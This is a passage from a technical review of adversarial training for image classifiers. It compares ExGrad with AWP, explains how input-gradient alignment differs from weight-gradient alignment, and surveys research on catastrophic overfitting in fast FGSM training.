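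The table below gives averages over three runs. The PGD attack uses 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 10 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet-100.

| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-4 | AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
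| | ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | AWP | 86.13% | 58.52% | 53.51% |
| | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 85.30% | 58.97% | 53.98% |
| | ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 84.58% | 61.77% | 52.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-4 | AWP | 53.96% | 31.28% | 25.78% |
| | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 57.80% | 32.71% | 27.53% |
| | ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 54.32% | 32.99% | 27.63% |
| ImageNet-100, WRN-28-4 | AWP | 73.02% | 49.09% | 43.21% |
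| | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 73.53% | 50.81% | 45.36% |
| | ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 71.24% | 50.61% | 45.57% |

On CIFAR-10, the gains from stronger subtraction disappear under AutoAttack. At R = 1.0 on the smaller network, ExGrad is 2.47 points ahead of AWP under PGD-20 but 0.36 points behind under AutoAttack. This weakens the evidence from the intervention, which used the same network, dataset and R but measured robustness only with PGD-20. At R = 0.8, ExGrad leads AWP under AutoAttack by 0.18 points on the smaller network and 0.47 on the larger one. These differences could be due to variation between runs.

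The trial steps may explain why larger values of R do better against PGD-20. These steps measure margins on perturbations from an untargeted PGD attack, so ExGrad can improve those margins while leaving the network vulnerable to perturbations that a targeted attack would find. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion depends on the attack and suggest using several attacks in the trial steps.

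This problem was large in an earlier method, geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), which gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary, somewhat as ExGrad's criterion favours images with small margins. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the network's class scores by ten before running the attack. GAIRAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 43.89%, compared with a published 53.76% under ordinary PGD-20. Running PGD for 200 steps had barely lowered accuracy. ExGrad's AutoAttack results make a hidden weakness of this size less likely, since AutoAttack includes a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled.

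CIFAR-100 provides the best evidence for ExGrad. At R = 0.8, it beats AWP by 3.84 points in clean accuracy and 1.75 points under AutoAttack, well beyond the variation between runs. The gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy is also slightly smaller than for AWP. On ImageNet-100, ExGrad beats AWP by 2.15 points under AutoAttack, but AWP did worse than ordinary adversarial training, which reached 75.86% clean accuracy and 44.81% under AutoAttack. ExGrad at R = 0.8 is only 0.55 points more robust than ordinary adversarial training and loses 2.33 points of clean accuracy.

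We can't yet attribute the CIFAR-100 gains to subtraction. The published coefficients and interventions are for CIFAR-10, and the interventions all used R = 1.0. At R = 0.8, the clean coefficient can't fall below −0.12. No coefficient can exceed 0.79, so ExGrad must mix g_w with at least one other gradient. The benefit could come from combining g_a and g_w rather than from subtraction. Training on CIFAR-100 with R = 0.8 and the clean coefficient fixed at zero, then testing with AutoAttack, would distinguish between the two explanations.

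ExGrad takes 1.45 times as long per epoch as AWP, mainly because it needs two more backward passes and the trial steps. The trained network is no larger or slower. For every method, Ye and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set. This probably makes the PGD results too optimistic and may favour a method that selects its updates by their effect on PGD examples. No independent replication had appeared by early October 2026.

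## Does the alignment of input gradients measure the same thing?

Several papers on adversarial training use "gradient alignment" to mean the cosine between input gradients at two nearby points. That cosine measures how the loss surface bends around an image, whereas the cosine between g_c and g_a measures how the clean and adversarial training signals combine in a weight update. Either cosine can be high while the other is low.

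### Two small examples

A linear classifier for two classes, with the score w·x and no bias term, has the input gradient −y q(x) w, where q(x) is again the probability of the wrong class. An attack changes q(x) but not w, so the clean and adversarial input gradients always have a cosine of 1. The weight gradient is −y q(x) x, so its direction depends on the input. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, the clean and adversarial weight gradients, g_c and g_a, had a cosine of −0.43.

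Parallel input gradients don't make this classifier robust. If the classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.1, the attack lowers the score of an input labeled +1 from 2 to −1.3, so the classifier mislabels it.

For the opposite case, suppose a classifier has one positive weight θ, one input x and the score θ(1 + x²), and the label is +1. The weight gradient is −q(x)(1 + x²), which is negative for every x, so g_c and g_a always have the same sign. But the input gradient is −2q(x)θx, which changes sign at zero. If x is 0.1 and the budget is 0.3, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves x to −0.2, where the input gradient has the opposite sign. This step goes past x = 0, where the score is lowest, and raises the score from 1.01θ to 1.04θ, so the attack lowers the loss. A step of 0.1 would have reached the worst input.

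### Catastrophic overfitting

Such failures matter because adversarial training takes much less compute with single-step attacks. FGSM needs one input gradient per batch, while PGD needs one for every step. If the input gradient keeps the same direction everywhere within the perturbation budget, FGSM finds the worst perturbation and PGD's extra steps are unnecessary.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how nearly this holds by averaging

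cos( ∇_x L(θ, x, y), ∇_x L(θ, x + η, y) )

over many images, where η changes each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. The second point is random, so the measure requires no attack.

They used it to study catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses robustness to PGD during single-step adversarial training. In one run, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Its robustness collapsed around epoch 23, in less than one epoch.

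| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Cosine between input gradients | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The perturbations found by FGSM and PGD also stopped pointing in similar directions. The network had learned to defeat the attack used in training but had no robustness to a stronger one.

The weight gradients may behave differently from the input gradients during a collapse. Once FGSM no longer makes images harder to classify, a g_a computed on FGSM images may resemble g_c, as it can after any failed attack. The weight gradients would then become more aligned while the input gradients became less aligned. One could test this by computing both cosines through a collapse, first with g_a from FGSM and then with g_a from PGD.

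The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which are small patterns of weights that the network applies to every part of an image. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

The formula for a network with one filter shows why noise matters. A ReLU unit contributes to the input gradient only where it is active. If all the output weights have the same size, the cosine between the input gradients of the original and noisy images is the number of patches active in both, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers active in each. If the filter is active on 4 of 100 patches in the original image and on 50 after adding noise, with 2 in common, the cosine is 2/√200, or about 0.14.

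### What GradAlign achieved

GradAlign adds a penalty to FGSM training equal to λ times one minus the cosine above, where λ here sets the penalty's strength. Training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM because it requires differentiating the input gradients with respect to the weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested each network on CIFAR-10 at the perturbation budget used in its training, using 50-step PGD with ten restarts, and obtained the following averages over five runs.

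| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both perturbation sizes, though its networks were less robust than those trained with ten-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign networks had 44.54% accuracy at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, so gradient masking doesn't explain the improvement.

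Raising the cosine didn't help when there was no collapse to prevent. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD at 8/255 changed robust accuracy from 48.43% to 47.76%. On ImageNet at 4/255, where FGSM training was already stable, robust accuracy was 30.6% without GradAlign and 30.5% with it. These results suggest that input alignment matters because it keeps the training attack effective, and that increasing it further doesn't make a network more robust.

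A random start also shortens the average perturbation, which may help because the linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by reducing the FGSM step to 7/255 without a random start. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35%, close to the 45.60% with a random start. But perturbation length can't be the whole explanation, since a later method, N-FGSM, avoids collapse by adding stronger noise, even though its perturbations are larger.

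### Non-robust features can trigger the collapse

The cosine shows that the loss surface has become strongly curved, but not why. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) looked for a cause in the data. They added a fixed, class-specific pattern to every CIFAR-10 image and varied its strength β. They then ran FGSM training with budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, at which training on the original dataset does not collapse.

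When the patterns' strength β was much smaller than the attack budget, the network did not use the patterns and robustness barely changed. When β was much larger, the patterns were enough for robust classification. When β was close to the budget, robust accuracy fell to zero. Patterns of that strength identify the class of a clean image but are not enough under attack, partly because ordinary images contain traces of the same patterns.

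To find out which features the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images without patterns and on images with another class's pattern. With β at 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, PGD training produced a network that used both the patterns and the original image content. FGSM training did the same until it collapsed at about epoch 8. The network then relied on the patterns alone, much like a network with standard training.

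The curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels rose early in both PGD and FGSM adversarial training. It then levelled off under PGD but kept rising under FGSM, where it ended about 100 times higher. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that combining simple and complex features requires a more non-linear network, and that this non-linearity can then make FGSM ineffective. When that happens, the network can keep the training loss low without using the complex features.

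A control experiment supports the first part of this explanation. Everything that overlapped with the patterns was removed from each image, so that the two kinds of feature could not interact. The curvature stayed low, and no combination of β and budget caused a collapse.

The evidence is less complete for ordinary images. Filtering out fine detail from CIFAR-10 prevented the collapse at 8/255, raising robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0%, but at 16/255 robust accuracy stayed at 0.0%. Non-robust features could still connect the two kinds of alignment. They can make the clean and adversarial losses require different changes to the same weights, and they can also let the network lower its training loss by defeating a weak attack.

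### Newer accounts of the collapse

*SORA*, a 2026 paper by Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, measures the cosine along the direction of the attack. Its measure, PertAlign, compares the input gradient at FGSM's random starting point with the input gradient at the perturbed image. Single-step training already computes almost everything this requires, so the extra cost is negligible. For a small step α, with h as the rate at which the input gradient changes along the step, divided by the gradient's length,

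1 − PertAlign ≈ ½α²‖h_⊥‖²,

where h_⊥ is the part of h at right angles to the gradient. Curvature that only lengthens or shortens the gradient therefore has no effect on the cosine.

In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign and GradAlign's cosine both began to fall at about batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly separated. After a collapse, a network trained with a budget of 8/255 could withstand an FGSM step of 6/255 but fail at 2/255, which Teymourian and colleagues call "epsilon overfitting". A smaller step also worked better in the quadratic example.

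Their training method shortens the attack's step when the input gradient changes too much along it. On the medical image dataset PathMNIST, it reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without the calculated step size, but only to 45.35% without the random variation in step size. The small second drop is weak support for their claim that a lack of variety in the perturbations drives the collapse. On CIFAR-10, the calculated step stayed at its maximum after the first few batches, so the adjustment can't explain much of the method's performance there.

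*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another early sign. Shortly before a collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images, as FGSM did in the quadratic example. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the onset of collapse to how concentrated the gradient is. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger.

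*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the network's weights. Pan saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two of these checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The network with averaged weights stayed robust throughout, and its cosine never fell below 0.75.

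Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the collapsed network. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. In his account, FGSM training can't correct the drift because the drift barely changes its loss. A g_a computed with PGD should behave differently, since the PGD loss presumably rises sharply along at least part of that line. FGSM and PGD gradients at the same weights could therefore lead to very different conclusions about whether a step does harm.

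The attack-direction cosine, measured every 50 batches, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before robustness collapsed. This is a longer warning than Teymourian and colleagues found, but the two papers measured different cosines.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight points. Adding this to a stronger single-step method gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.99% for GradAlign, and none of the four runs collapsed. Only one of them needed a reset, so most of this lead comes from the underlying method. The resets also failed to stabilize plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifted too.

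### Cosines along an attack's path

Input-gradient alignment can also describe how an attack proceeds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained three small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. One was trained only on clean images, and the other two were trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss, with perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For each network, Durgule ran one 20-step PGD attack on each of 3,000 correctly classified images and computed the cosine between the input gradients at successive steps.

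| Training budget | Cosine at the first step, mean ± standard deviation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.758 ± 0.208 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.198 ± 0.300 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The network with the lower and more varied initial cosine was far more robust at an attack budget of 0.2. Durgule concludes that strong robustness doesn't require consistently high alignment. However, the cosines were measured on attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks differ by only 2.28 points. To explain the 60-point gap at 0.2, we would need the cosines from attacks at that budget.

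Durgule finds that the number of steps before an image is misclassified separates the networks more clearly. But at a budget of 0.1, the robust accuracies imply that about 85% of correctly classified images remain so under attack in one network and 89% in the other, so any separation at that budget should be modest.

He also didn't run AutoAttack, so PGD may have overestimated the robustness of the network with the lower cosine. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how large this overestimate can be in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a class and gets a reward if it is right. The training procedure chose a class at random half of the time.

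On CIFAR-10, the cosine between successive attack gradients was about 0.8 for an ordinary six-layer network and about −0.2 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. A low cosine slows an attack because its steps partly cancel. Zou and colleagues used 250 steps of length 0.3 and an ℓ2 limit of 7. The attack would reach that limit in 24 steps if they all pointed the same way. If all the steps were orthogonal, the full 250 would move the input only 0.3 × √250, or about 4.7, and negative cosines would shorten the distance further.

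| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |
| Examples made on an ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The advantage under PGD almost disappears under the other attacks. The reinforcement-learning network still had adversarial examples, but PGD failed to find them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. That combination reached 36.27% under AutoPGD, compared with 24.87% for ordinary adversarial training. The networks trained by reinforcement learning were also trained for 20 times as many epochs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal.

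### What input alignment can diagnose

Input alignment is a good test of whether the loss is close to linear around an image, and therefore whether one FGSM step can replace a longer attack. A sudden drop in alignment during single-step training is a reason to run PGD immediately. A gradual decline is less worrying, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw one on ImageNet without a collapse.

The cosine doesn't measure how much damage the worst perturbation does. The linear classifier had a cosine of 1 and no protection against its attack. A low cosine is also ambiguous, because it can occur when the network is robust or when the attack fails to find damaging perturbations that exist. Testing with AutoAttack and with adversarial examples from another network can help distinguish these cases.

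Input-gradient alignment cannot establish whether the clean and adversarial losses conflict over how the weights should change. That requires comparing the weight gradients, g_c and g_a. Input alignment is still a useful check when g_a comes from a single-step attack, because a low cosine between the input gradients can mean that the attack failed.
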